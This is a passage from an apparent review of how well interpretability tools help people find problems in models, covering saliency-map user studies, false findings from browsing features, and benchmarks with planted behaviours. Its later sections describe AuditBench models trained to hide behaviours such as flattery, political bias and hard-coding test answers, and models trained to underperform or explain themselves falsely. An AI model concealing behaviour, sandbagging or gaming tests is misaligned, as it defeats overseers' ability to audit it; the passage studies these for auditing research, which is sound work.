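| GradCAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |

People who had seen GradCAM maps predicted the husky classifier's outputs 21 percentage points better than people who had seen none, which is one of the clearest successes for any of these displays. The comparison with an uninformative map shows that not just any highlighting would help. The maps probably worked so well because the background is in a different part of the picture from the animal. A map can show that the classifier relies on snow instead of fur, but it can't separate properties in the same place, such as colour and shape. On ordinary photographs,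 where the causes of errors were more varied, the maps gave little or no help.

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) found that saliency maps could make people worse at guessing a classifier's wrong answers. They showed 150 online workers images that a classifier had mislabeled and asked them to pick the wrong label it had given from five options. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81% without saliency maps and 73% with them. In the second, which used the same 200 images for both groups and kept the groups separate, accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them.

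In the second experiment, the maps most clearly reduced people's accuracy on two kinds of classifier error. Accuracy fell from 84% to 66% when the classifier had confused two things that look alike, and from 59% to 41% when it had probably relied on the background or scene. The other four options were random, so people could often identify a look-alike by choosing the option that most resembled the object. The maps may have distracted them from doing this, though the experiment didn't test that explanation. When the classifier had relied on only part of an object, accuracy was slightly higher with maps (57% compared with 52%), but the difference could be due to chance.

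Prior beliefs can also distort such comparisons, because people may predict what a model should answer rather than what it will answer. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) reports that two explanation methods helped people in standard tests of reading-comprehension models, but that conclusions about the best models changed when the researchers controlled for these beliefs.

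### A map that gave away the answer

Even a display that contains the right answer may not help people reach it. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave two tasks to 43 people with machine learning experience. In one, they judged which of two models was more likely to classify a picture correctly. Both models were supposed to detect trains and buses, but one had learned from mislabelled pictures and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In the other task, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer.

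Some participants saw real saliency maps, and others saw artificial "oracle" maps designed to be as helpful as possible. In the task with two models, the difference between the two oracle maps always showed the right answer. Participants with oracle maps were right 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those without maps. On the blurring task, the figures were 68.1% and 56.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with about six people per group, the study could have missed a useful improvement. Still, 75.6% is far below the 100% that participants could have reached by reading the oracle maps correctly.

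The maps had a mixed effect on people's descriptions of the models. Five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned the mistakes on cars and other vehicles, compared with one of the six people without maps. The researchers emphasize this improvement, but with so few people it could easily be luck. The evidence of harm on the blurring task is stronger. Five of six people without maps noticed that blurring never turned a "no" into a "yes", but only three of 24 with real maps did. The researchers suggest that people who studied the map for each picture may have missed simple patterns across pictures. A researcher who moves from one feature page to the next could miss patterns in the same way.

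### Knowing what to look for

A tool may be more useful for checking for a suspected problem than for finding an unknown one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, such as a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers warned only half of the groups about possible shortcuts.

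None of the three kinds of explanation helped participants detect the shortcut when they had no warning. After a warning, only TCAV helped, and only with shortcuts that were easy to see. TCAV is the closest of the three to an exploration tool. It finds a direction for a concept in the network's activations and measures how strongly a class's score depends on that direction. But the user has to name the concept first, so TCAV can confirm that a classifier uses stripes only if the user thinks to test for them.

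The result depends on ratings, which measure only indirectly what people noticed. In pilot studies for Two4Two, participants said a model was fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some people in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment may likewise have spotted a shortcut without thinking it serious enough to reject the classifier.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Professional experience doesn't remove these problems, though it may reduce them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The study used two tools, neither of which shows the inside of a neural network. Six participants looked for problems using charts from a generalized additive model (GAM), a simple model whose charts show exactly how each input affects the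 prediction. The other five used charts from SHAP, which explains a model's outputs by giving each input a share of the credit.

The researchers had planted or identified six problems, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Ten of the 11 saw that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, which they could have worked out without a chart. They did worse on the four problems hidden in the data, noticing them in only 11 of 44 opportunities. To create one of these, the researchers changed the ages of some high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart. One participant saw the spike, couldn't explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

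In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, so they weren't accepting the charts entirely at face value. But they were no less willing to use the model, and no more likely to mention suspicions about it. Only 1.9% to 5.6% of people in the survey, depending on the chart, could accurately explain what the scores meant.

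Some results were encouraging. People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, so the choice of display matters. People who read the charts more accurately tended to be more confident in their understanding (correlation 0.49), and those with more machine learning experience were more cautious about using the model. Kaur and colleagues had no group without a tool, so their results show that people overlooked problems while using the charts but can't show whether the charts caused this.

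### Newcomers and researchers with live tools

Recent studies have let people explore the inside of a language model, but they haven't tested whether people's conclusions about a particular model are correct. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that shows the words each layer seems to favour and lets users drag an activation from one prompt into another. They compared it with Transformer Explainer, which teaches how a small language model is built. After using one of the tools, 61 non-experts answered 13 questions about language models in general. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the other group 8.66, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more correct answers with PatchLens). The two groups rated their own understanding about equally.

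PatchLens encouraged people to experiment. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with one of 29 in the other group. The study didn't check whether these prompts led to correct conclusions.

In an earlier workshop by the same researchers, thirteen philosophy graduate students examined a language model layer by layer, and nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student gave the model pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, although the model's final answer began with "co", presumably for "copilot". The student suspected a gender stereotype but didn't know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this one prompt.

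Experienced researchers have had similar difficulties. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability spent 30 minutes using SAEfarer to examine a classifier of news articles. They gave the tool a good usability score, 79 out of 100, and found its feature rankings helpful for investigating errors. But some had trouble reproducing a feature's behaviour in the test box. The tool shows only a short excerpt of each article, and a feature's activation can depend on words outside the excerpt, so pasting the visible text into the box may give a different result. The study didn't score the students' conclusions about the classifier, so the usability rating doesn't show whether those conclusions were correct.

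## Why does open-ended browsing produce false findings?

A researcher who browses freely chooses which features to open, skip and tell colleagues about. Even researchers who judge each feature fairly well will collect false findings, because they have thousands of chances to see a pattern and mostly follow up the features that seem to have one. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

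### How many findings would be false?

A statistical test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is nothing to find. Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues calculate in *Towards Sustainable Insights* that someone who runs 20 such tests has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰).

People who scan feature pages judge, without a formal test, whether the passages on each page have something in common. Suppose a researcher opens 1,000 features, of which 100 have a simple pattern. The researcher notices 80% of the real patterns and also sees patterns in 10% of the other 900 features, which gives 80 true findings and 90 false ones. If the researcher then tests every finding on fresh inputs, and 80% of the true findings and 5% of the false ones pass, 64 true findings and four or five false ones remain.

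| Stage | Features with a pattern | Features without one | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 100 | 900 | |
| Looked patterned | 80 | 90 | 90/170 = 53% |
| Passed the test | 64 | 4.5 | 4.5/68.5 = 7% |

The researcher judged 890 of the 1,000 features correctly, yet more than half of the findings were false before the test. The assumed 10% chance of seeing a pattern where none exists isn't extreme, since both annotators in the BERT study saw a pattern in 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences, or about 14%.

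The result depends heavily on how common real patterns are. If only 10 of the 1,000 features had a real pattern, browsing would give 8 true findings and 99 false ones. After the same test, 6.4 true and about 5 false findings would remain, so 44% would still be false.

Opening more features of the same kind doesn't change these shares, but it does produce more false matches when a researcher is looking for one particular thing, such as a feature for lying. If one irrelevant feature in 1,000 looks like a lying feature, a researcher searching through an SAE with 16,384 features would find about 16 lookalikes, whether or not a real one exists.

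The test in this example works well because false patterns rarely pass it. The song pattern for neuron 221 in BERT would have been harder to rule out, because it would probably have appeared in new questions from Quora too. If half of the 90 false findings passed the test, 45 would remain alongside the 64 true ones, and 41% of the remaining findings would be false. The new inputs should therefore also come from new sources.

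Testing a feature on fresh inputs also shows only what activates it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that a feature's association with a behaviour is a poor guide to its effect on that behaviour. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Silencing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, while silencing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after the main analysis, but the wider results are similar. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions from associations got the direction of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from the model's derivatives.

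### When a program does the browsing

When a tool ranks or recommends displays, users may not realize how many comparisons it made to choose the one they see. Binnig and colleagues demonstrated this with 104 people's answers to 86 mostly unrelated questions. Their reimplementation of SeeDB, a system that suggests interesting charts, recommended 708,109 of about two million possible charts. In the same data, people who had been in a sauna were also more likely to know that Mike Stonebraker, a database researcher, is not a character in *The Simpsons*. That link passed an ordinary significance test (p = 0.036), and a user who saw only that chart would have no reason to doubt the result.

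Brain researchers learned a similar lesson in 2009, when a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon's brain. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a randomly initialized BERT, where some of the many measurements correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at the 5% level.

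Researchers with labelled inputs can correct for the number of comparisons. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) examined the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. For each feature, a program generated a fake one with the same correlations with the other features but no independent link to the labels. A classifier then received the real and fake features together. If a feature is irrelevant to the labels, the classifier should be about as likely to rely more on the fake as on the real one. The number of fakes it favors by a wide margin therefore estimates how many irrelevant features it favors by a wide margin. Of the 512 features, 129 passed a threshold meant to keep false findings to 10%.

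Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but this doesn't follow, because a feature can carry some information and still miss the threshold. The method also assumes that activations are normally distributed, which is doubtful for features that are often exactly zero. Even so, it estimates an error rate for a whole list of features, which researchers can't get by reading the features' pages one by one.

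### Experiments with known answers

*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how many false findings people report when they explore data freely. Its 28 participants were university students who had used data analysis tools and taken introductory statistics. Each had up to 15 minutes to explore invented records about shoppers or sleepers, using bar charts, heat maps and filters, and to write down any observations they thought were reliable.

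The researchers had generated the data, so they knew which observations were true. They linked the attributes in pairs, so the 12 attributes in the shopping data had 6 real relationships among 66 possible pairs. Real patterns were about as rare as in the worked example.

On average, the students reported 5.5 findings each, and 62.5% of a student's findings were false. Almost all the false findings were claims that a difference or relationship existed. Of 119 such claims, 91 were false, compared with one of the 36 claims that none existed. Students who rated their statistical background more highly were no more accurate, though 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

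The researchers and each student then watched a recording of the student's session, which showed where the student had looked. They counted 620 comparisons that students had made without reporting anything, four for every reported finding. When the researchers tested the reported findings statistically on the same data, the average share of false positive claims fell from 74% to 11%. It fell to about 5% when they used fresh data or corrected for the unreported comparisons as well.

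People make fewer mistakes when someone else supplies the question. Battle and Heer gave 27 users of the charting program Tableau specific questions about three datasets, and about 20% of the answers were wrong (*Characterizing Exploratory Visual Analysis*, 2019). One question asked which of four parts of an aircraft suffers the most damage. That leaves much less room for false findings than a request to report anything reliable. The Tableau users may also have been better at analysing data than the students, so the difference can't be attributed to the task alone.

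*Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) raises different objections to the 60% figure. The students lost nothing by reporting a false finding, so they may have tried to report as many findings as they could. Their charts also didn't show how uncertain the averages were.

Sarma and colleagues ran an experiment with 180 online workers, who saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at a time. Each chart showed the profits of 20 of the 200 stores in a region, and participants decided whether the region's stores were profitable on average. They won 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and lost 150 for doing so wrongly. For marking a region as unprofitable, they won 10 points if they were right and lost 40 if they were wrong. Marking a region as profitable therefore had the higher expected score only if the region was more than 64% likely to be profitable.

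One group saw a dot for each store, another saw the average with an interval around it, and the third saw a curve of the average's likely values. Of the regions that people marked as profitable, 39% were not profitable in the interval group and 34% were not in the curve group. Testing each region separately without correction would have given an error rate of 43% to 46%, and the group that saw only dots had a higher rate than that. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would have given 5% to 17%.

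Showing uncertainty helped, although it also led people to miss more of the profitable regions. We can't tell from the experiment whether the penalties helped, because every group had the same ones. Hardly anyone seems to have adjusted for the number of charts. Only two participants described doing anything like it, and false positives were about as likely with 20 charts as with 12.

These experiments used charts of data, not the insides of neural networks, so their percentages don't apply to feature browsers. The false patterns in the charts came mostly from small samples, while those on a feature page often come from showing only the most extreme examples from one dataset. Checking a pattern on new data is easier with a network, because a researcher can run it on thousands of new texts in minutes, whereas a company that wants another year of sales figures has to wait.

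### Flexible choices, favourite hunches and the feeling of understanding

Someone browsing features has more chances to find a pattern than the number of features they open, because they can also switch to another layer, SAE or source of text, and decide how many exceptions to allow for a label. With three layers, two SAEs, four sources and two standards for a good fit, they can examine one idea in 48 ways. If each way had an independent 5% chance of supporting a false idea, there would be a 91% chance that at least one did. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

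The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. Each choice seems natural at the time, so the researcher doesn't think of it as one of many attempts. Pu and Kay, in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, define the problem as flexibility in an analysis that nobody accounts for and that makes its conclusions unreliable. As evidence, they cite a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and found substantially smaller effects than the originals. Selective publication can also cause such a decline, so forking paths may not explain all of it. For SAE features, the label-scoring experiments are more direct evidence that such choices matter, since a new sample of passages alone changed which labels ranked highest.

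Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, makes a wrong hunch harder to drop. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated a form of it in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed sets that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. These sets all followed the real rule, which was that the numbers increase. A set such as 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake. Someone who tests the hunch "dog walking accessories" with ten sentences about leads is making the same error.

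A feature page encourages researchers to attend only to supporting evidence, because it presents a label above passages that mostly fit it. Pu and Kay suggest that analysts who do this will reach conclusions that don't generalize, but they don't test the claim. One data scientist dismissed a clear warning sign by accepting a planted spike in a chart without being able to explain it, though a single case can't show how common this is.

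People may also stop testing because they feel they already understand. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an illusion of explanatory depth. People rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then tried to explain step by step how the devices work. Their ratings fell after the attempt, which suggests they had mistaken familiarity for understanding. The data scientists who missed most of a model's hidden problems but rated their understanding of its charts highly may have had a similar illusion. A single rating can't establish this, because the evidence for the illusion is a fall in ratings after people try to explain.

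### Does interactivity help or harm?

Interactive displays let people test a hunch immediately, but they also make it easier to form more hunches. Experiments comparing interactive and static explanations have had mixed results.

The clearest benefit comes from *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), in which people without technical training learned about a model's decisions from either a fixed explanation or a dialogue. Those who could ask questions became significantly better at predicting those decisions, while those given the fixed explanation often didn't change their predictions. People who asked specific questions about individual attributes improved most, though they might have learned more from any explanation. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) also cites an earlier experiment in which interactive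 explanations improved people's understanding of a model.

Other kinds of interaction are less reliable. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024) tested an interface that let people choose which parts of a bird photograph a classifier should compare with its training photographs. They could see how the classifier's prediction changed before accepting or rejecting its original answer. Their decisions were not consistently more accurate than with static explanations, possibly because they could keep changing the selection until the classifier gave the answer they expected.

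In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 24 people used interactive explanations of another bird classifier for about 90 minutes. The controls helped them find the information they wanted and explore beyond the immediate task, but some controls sometimes overwhelmed them. These findings describe how people experienced the explanations, not whether they understood the classifier correctly.

Interactive charts may also lead people to form hunches sooner. In *Charting EDA*, Wootton, Fox and colleagues watched 13 people who analyse data professionally explore one dataset with static charts and another with interactive ones. With interactive charts, they commented on relationships 15% earlier and made more complex observations. But everyone used the static charts first, so practice may explain some of the difference. The analysis also counted observations without reporting how many were correct.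 In the students' experiment, most positive observations were false.

None of these experiments tested a feature browser or an attribution graph. For now, the best argument for interactivity is that it lets people ask a specific question whose answer could prove them wrong. Users can do this with the test box on a feature page, but a map they can only pan and zoom mainly gives them more places to look.

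### When is a false lead cheap?

Defenders of exploration can accept all of this and still say it is meant to suggest hypotheses, not to establish them. John Tukey, the statistician who introduced the term "exploratory data analysis", took this view. Pu and Kay note that he called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to test their claims against alternatives and report their uncertainty, but exempts work that only generates hypotheses.

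A good defence of open-ended browsing is that some true hypotheses are hard to think of without a display. If researchers had been allowed to look only for what they already expected, they would not have discovered that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some of its rhymes.

The harm false leads do depends on how long it takes to test them. In the worked example, if testing a feature on fresh sentences takes ten minutes, checking all 170 leads takes about 28 hours, or 27 minutes for each of the 64 true findings that pass. If only 10 of the 1,000 features have a real pattern, each confirmed finding takes nearly three hours, which may still be worthwhile. But if each test takes a week, as a careful study of a circuit easily could, checking 170 leads would take more than three years. Most would never be tested, and 53% of the leads that researchers believed without testing would be false.

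Researchers can also waste time on a false lead before they test it. One student in Zgraggen and colleagues' experiment wrongly concluded that people who fall asleep faster sleep better, and spent the rest of the session looking for what affects how long people take to fall asleep.

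## How do tools perform on models whose hidden behaviour is known?

Zgraggen and colleagues could count their students' false findings because they had generated the data themselves. Researchers can score investigations of a neural network in the same way. They train the network to do something specific, give it to an investigator who doesn't know what that is, and compare the investigator's conclusion with the truth. The colour bias in Two4Two was planted in one small image classifier. Recent studies have planted behaviours in dozens or hundreds of language models, usually with AI agents as the investigators.

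### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional AI model called PRISM-4. Each copy has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model criticizes AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific laws, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

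The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked. Those trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. Testing tools is pointless if asking is enough, so the researchers also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate conversations from which another model has removed the confessions. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions, as examples of what not to write. It lowered the confession rate to 1% or 2%. The combinations of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two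 ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always talk to the PRISM-4 model, and in 12 of the 13 tool configurations it also had one extra tool or set of transcripts. Five of these configurations drew on the model's internals:

- a list of active SAE features
- the logit lens, which shows the words a middle layer seems to favour
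- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- two kinds of steering

The other seven changed how the agent prompted the model. For example, the agent could write the first words of the model's reply, or have the model write the user's side of a conversation. In three of the seven, a second language model produced up to 100 varied prompts at a time, so the agent didn't have to think of them.

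Each investigation ended with up to ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and configuration, for a total of 11,648.

AuditBench measures whether a tool helps an investigator find the planted behaviour, but not how many false findings come with it. An investigation with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a full success. Because every model has a planted behaviour, the score also doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one.

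### Varied prompts beat a look inside

In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent succeeded about 37% of the time with conversation alone. The two best tools, which generated varied prompts, raised this to over 50%. Tools that use the model's internals had mixed results. Activation oracles were the best of these, and beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours in models that had learned their behaviour from documents and been trained with SFT not to confess it. SAEs and the logit lens helped less. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and been trained with KTO, extra tools often made the agent do worse.

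The model that favours Anthropic staff shows why varied prompts work. It behaves normally until a user mentions working at Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, many of the invented users said they worked there. The agent then introduced itself the same way. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of the version trained on documents and in all 16 of the version trained on conversations. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped.

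SAE features had their own success story, with the model that opposes AI regulation. (The blog post's caption names a different behaviour and its text a different training method, but the paper is consistent.) The model had learned from documents and had SFT against confessing. The SAE tool listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. This led the agent to ask about AI policy until the model's bias became clear. The paper gives the number of successful investigations with several tools:

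| Tool added to conversation | Successes out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| SAE features | 3 |
| Steering towards confession | 5 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Varied prompts for the user's side | 16 |

The difference between three successes and none could be chance. If SAEs made no difference and three of the 32 investigations would have succeeded anyway, all three would fall in the SAE group 11% of the time. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 models that included this one, and that tuning covered the filter that selects which SAE features the agent sees. The case shows how a list of features can lead an agent to the right question, but it's weak evidence that this happens often.

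The SAE tool also offered much less than a feature browser. It returned a fixed list of labelled features from 50 prompts. The agent couldn't check the labels by looking at a feature's top-activating examples or typing a sentence into a test box, as someone using Neuronpedia could.

### The gap between a tool and its user

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' output without the agent. In one test, they put all of a tool's output into a single prompt and asked a language model for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, they told a language model the behaviour and had it judge whether each piece of output pointed towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

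Agents don't use good tools enough. They typically had the model write the user's side only five to ten times before going back to ordinary questions, even when told to do it often. When they could write the start of the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

Tools can also distract the agent using them. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on these false leads. Agents given transcripts from an automated auditing program found the behaviours the transcripts revealed, but missed others that they usually found without the transcripts.

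The last cause is that it is hard to get from a clue to a hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue for anyone who knows the answer. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never looked for the cheating. The judge who knew the answer may therefore have overrated some tools, because it only had to recognize a clue, while the agent had to work out what the clue pointed to.

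### Would people do better than the agents?

AuditBench used only AI investigators, so its percentages don't measure how well people would do. People probably show the same gap, though. Participants in Im and colleagues' study sometimes missed the right answer even when their saliency maps contained it, and one student in Zgraggen and colleagues' study spent much of a session on a false lead.

People may be better than the agent at other parts of the job. A researcher with a week could use a promising tool hundreds of times, and might recognize programming formats as a sign of cheating. The agent also ran on a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve, so these results do not establish a fixed limit on what the tools can do.

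The few tests with human investigators gave mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier "auditing game" in which three of four teams found a model's planted objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that had scored it during training. The teams' techniques included SAEs. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another game, in which human teams failed to find models trained to underperform on purpose. Each game involved only a few models, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Agents can repeat an investigation 16 times, which is the main reason to use them.

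Shenoy and colleagues have since outperformed all the earlier tools on AuditBench with a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They trained it using hundreds of models with known behaviours. An agent with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses internals. But the descriptions can be false. On the two models trained to underperform, 33.0% of answers mentioned some form of underperformance, as did 15.8% of answers from models without that training. Although the add-on isn't an exploration tool, a display that takes an afternoon to study should reveal something that the add-on's descriptions don't.

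### Hidden rules and misleading explanations

In AuditBench, a clever question can reveal the hidden behaviour, so a tool may help only by suggesting better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this benefit from what a tool reveals about the inside of a model. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten attributes. Each copy follows its own rule, which uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain it.

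Two language models again acted as the investigator. GPT-5.1 received ten cases with the planted model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of these it predicted correctly, with 90% intervals of about 2 points either way.

| Extra information | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
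|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully. When it didn't, only methods based on derivatives helped, and the best of these was RelP, which estimates how much each attribute affects the decision. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which are used in feature browsers and attribution graphs, made no reliable difference.

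To find out why, Zhong and colleagues tested whether each tool's scores distinguished the attributes in the rule from the others. SAE scores did no better than chance. Logit lens scores depended mostly on which attribute was being measured, regardless of whether the model used it. Probes have the same weakness. The SAEs may have lacked features for the planted rules because they came from Gemma Scope, which Google trained on ordinary Gemma models.

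Knowing what kind of rule to look for helped nearly as much as RelP. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten cases scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% without any access to the model's internals. A real investigator rarely knows in advance what kind of rule to look for.

### Planted triggers and a thousand people

In the largest test of this kind with human judges, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), the researchers planted 12 triggers in a ResNet50 image classifier. Four are patches, such as a smiley emoji that makes the classifier output "bullfrog". Four are visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four are everyday objects, such as a fork, which may make the classifier label a photograph "cicada".

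Nine tools each produced images meant to reveal the triggers. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and picked each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools. No single tool helped people pick the right trigger more than half the time. The people who saw all the images did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. Neither the individual tools nor the combination worked for the visual styles.

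Feature visualizations of internal units were less useful than a visualization of the output unit for the affected class. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that looking at units one by one brings in irrelevant features. Someone who browses units to find a fault in the whole model would face the same problem.

The task was easier than a real search in at least two ways. The tools started from the affected class, but somebody checking an unfamiliar classifier wouldn't know to suspect "bullfrog" among 1,000 classes. The judges also chose from eight options that included the true trigger, whereas AuditBench's agent had to come up with its own hypotheses.

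The researchers also gave the questions to CLIP, which did worse than people. An automated judge can therefore underestimate how much a display helps people, which is another reason not to treat AuditBench's scores as estimates of human performance. However, CLIP is far less capable than a current AI agent.

### Networks compiled from programs

When researchers plant a trigger in a network, they know the resulting behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program computes, at each position in a text, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks every "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, and a later layer averages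 the marks. If someone using an exploration tool concludes that the first of these layers detects "x", researchers can confirm from the program that this is right.

Compiled networks are unusually tidy because each variable in the program gets its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues compressed some of them into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary information and stored less important features in superposition. So even a network with a known program can have the overlapping features that make units in ordinary networks hard to interpret.

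A later benchmark, InterpBench, trains a new network to match each compiled one part by part, and penalizes parts outside the known circuit if they affect the output. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), this training gives weights and activations close to those of ordinary networks. *MIB* (2025) used the method to train a small model to complete "John gave a book to" with the right name. Because the true circuit is known, researchers can compute precision and recall for the connections a tool reports, just as they can for a feature label.

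*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tests explanations on 84 circuits and 163 components whose roles are known from the original programs. The test was built for AI agents, but it would also suit people using exploration tools.

Realistic test networks are hard to produce, however. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 programs to InterpBench but succeeded with only eight, because 21 of the retrained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and one program took too long to compile. The programs that succeeded may be simpler than those that failed, so a tool's score on them could be too optimistic.

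Researchers can test descriptions of a single unit without using a network. They write a function that acts like a unit and ask a person or a program to work out what it does by trying inputs. FIND, which Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes this approach, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists it among the benchmarks for interpretability methods. If the function returns 1 for any text containing the letters "coff" and 0 for everything else, the label "references to coffee" is wrong, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code. But an artificial unit has no network around it, so it can only test claims about what activates a unit.

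### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The usual objection to these tests is that a planted behaviour may be much easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this objection with results from 33 models with planted behaviours. The researchers compared each model's activations with those of the original model on unrelated text, and the differences alone often revealed the planted behaviour. They call these signals "artificially strong" and recommend mixing unrelated data into the training data.

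In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small language models. They adjusted the training so that versions of the same model showed the planted behaviour about equally often, so differences in how easy it was to find came mostly from something other than how often it appeared.

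Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average for these models with planted behaviours. Success fell to 16.3% for new models trained on the planted models' answers, even though the new models showed the behaviour about as often. This is possibly because the original training texts were written in an unnatural style, which left traces that the second round of training didn't pass on. Planting the behaviour during the model's normal training, instead of afterwards, also often made it harder to find.

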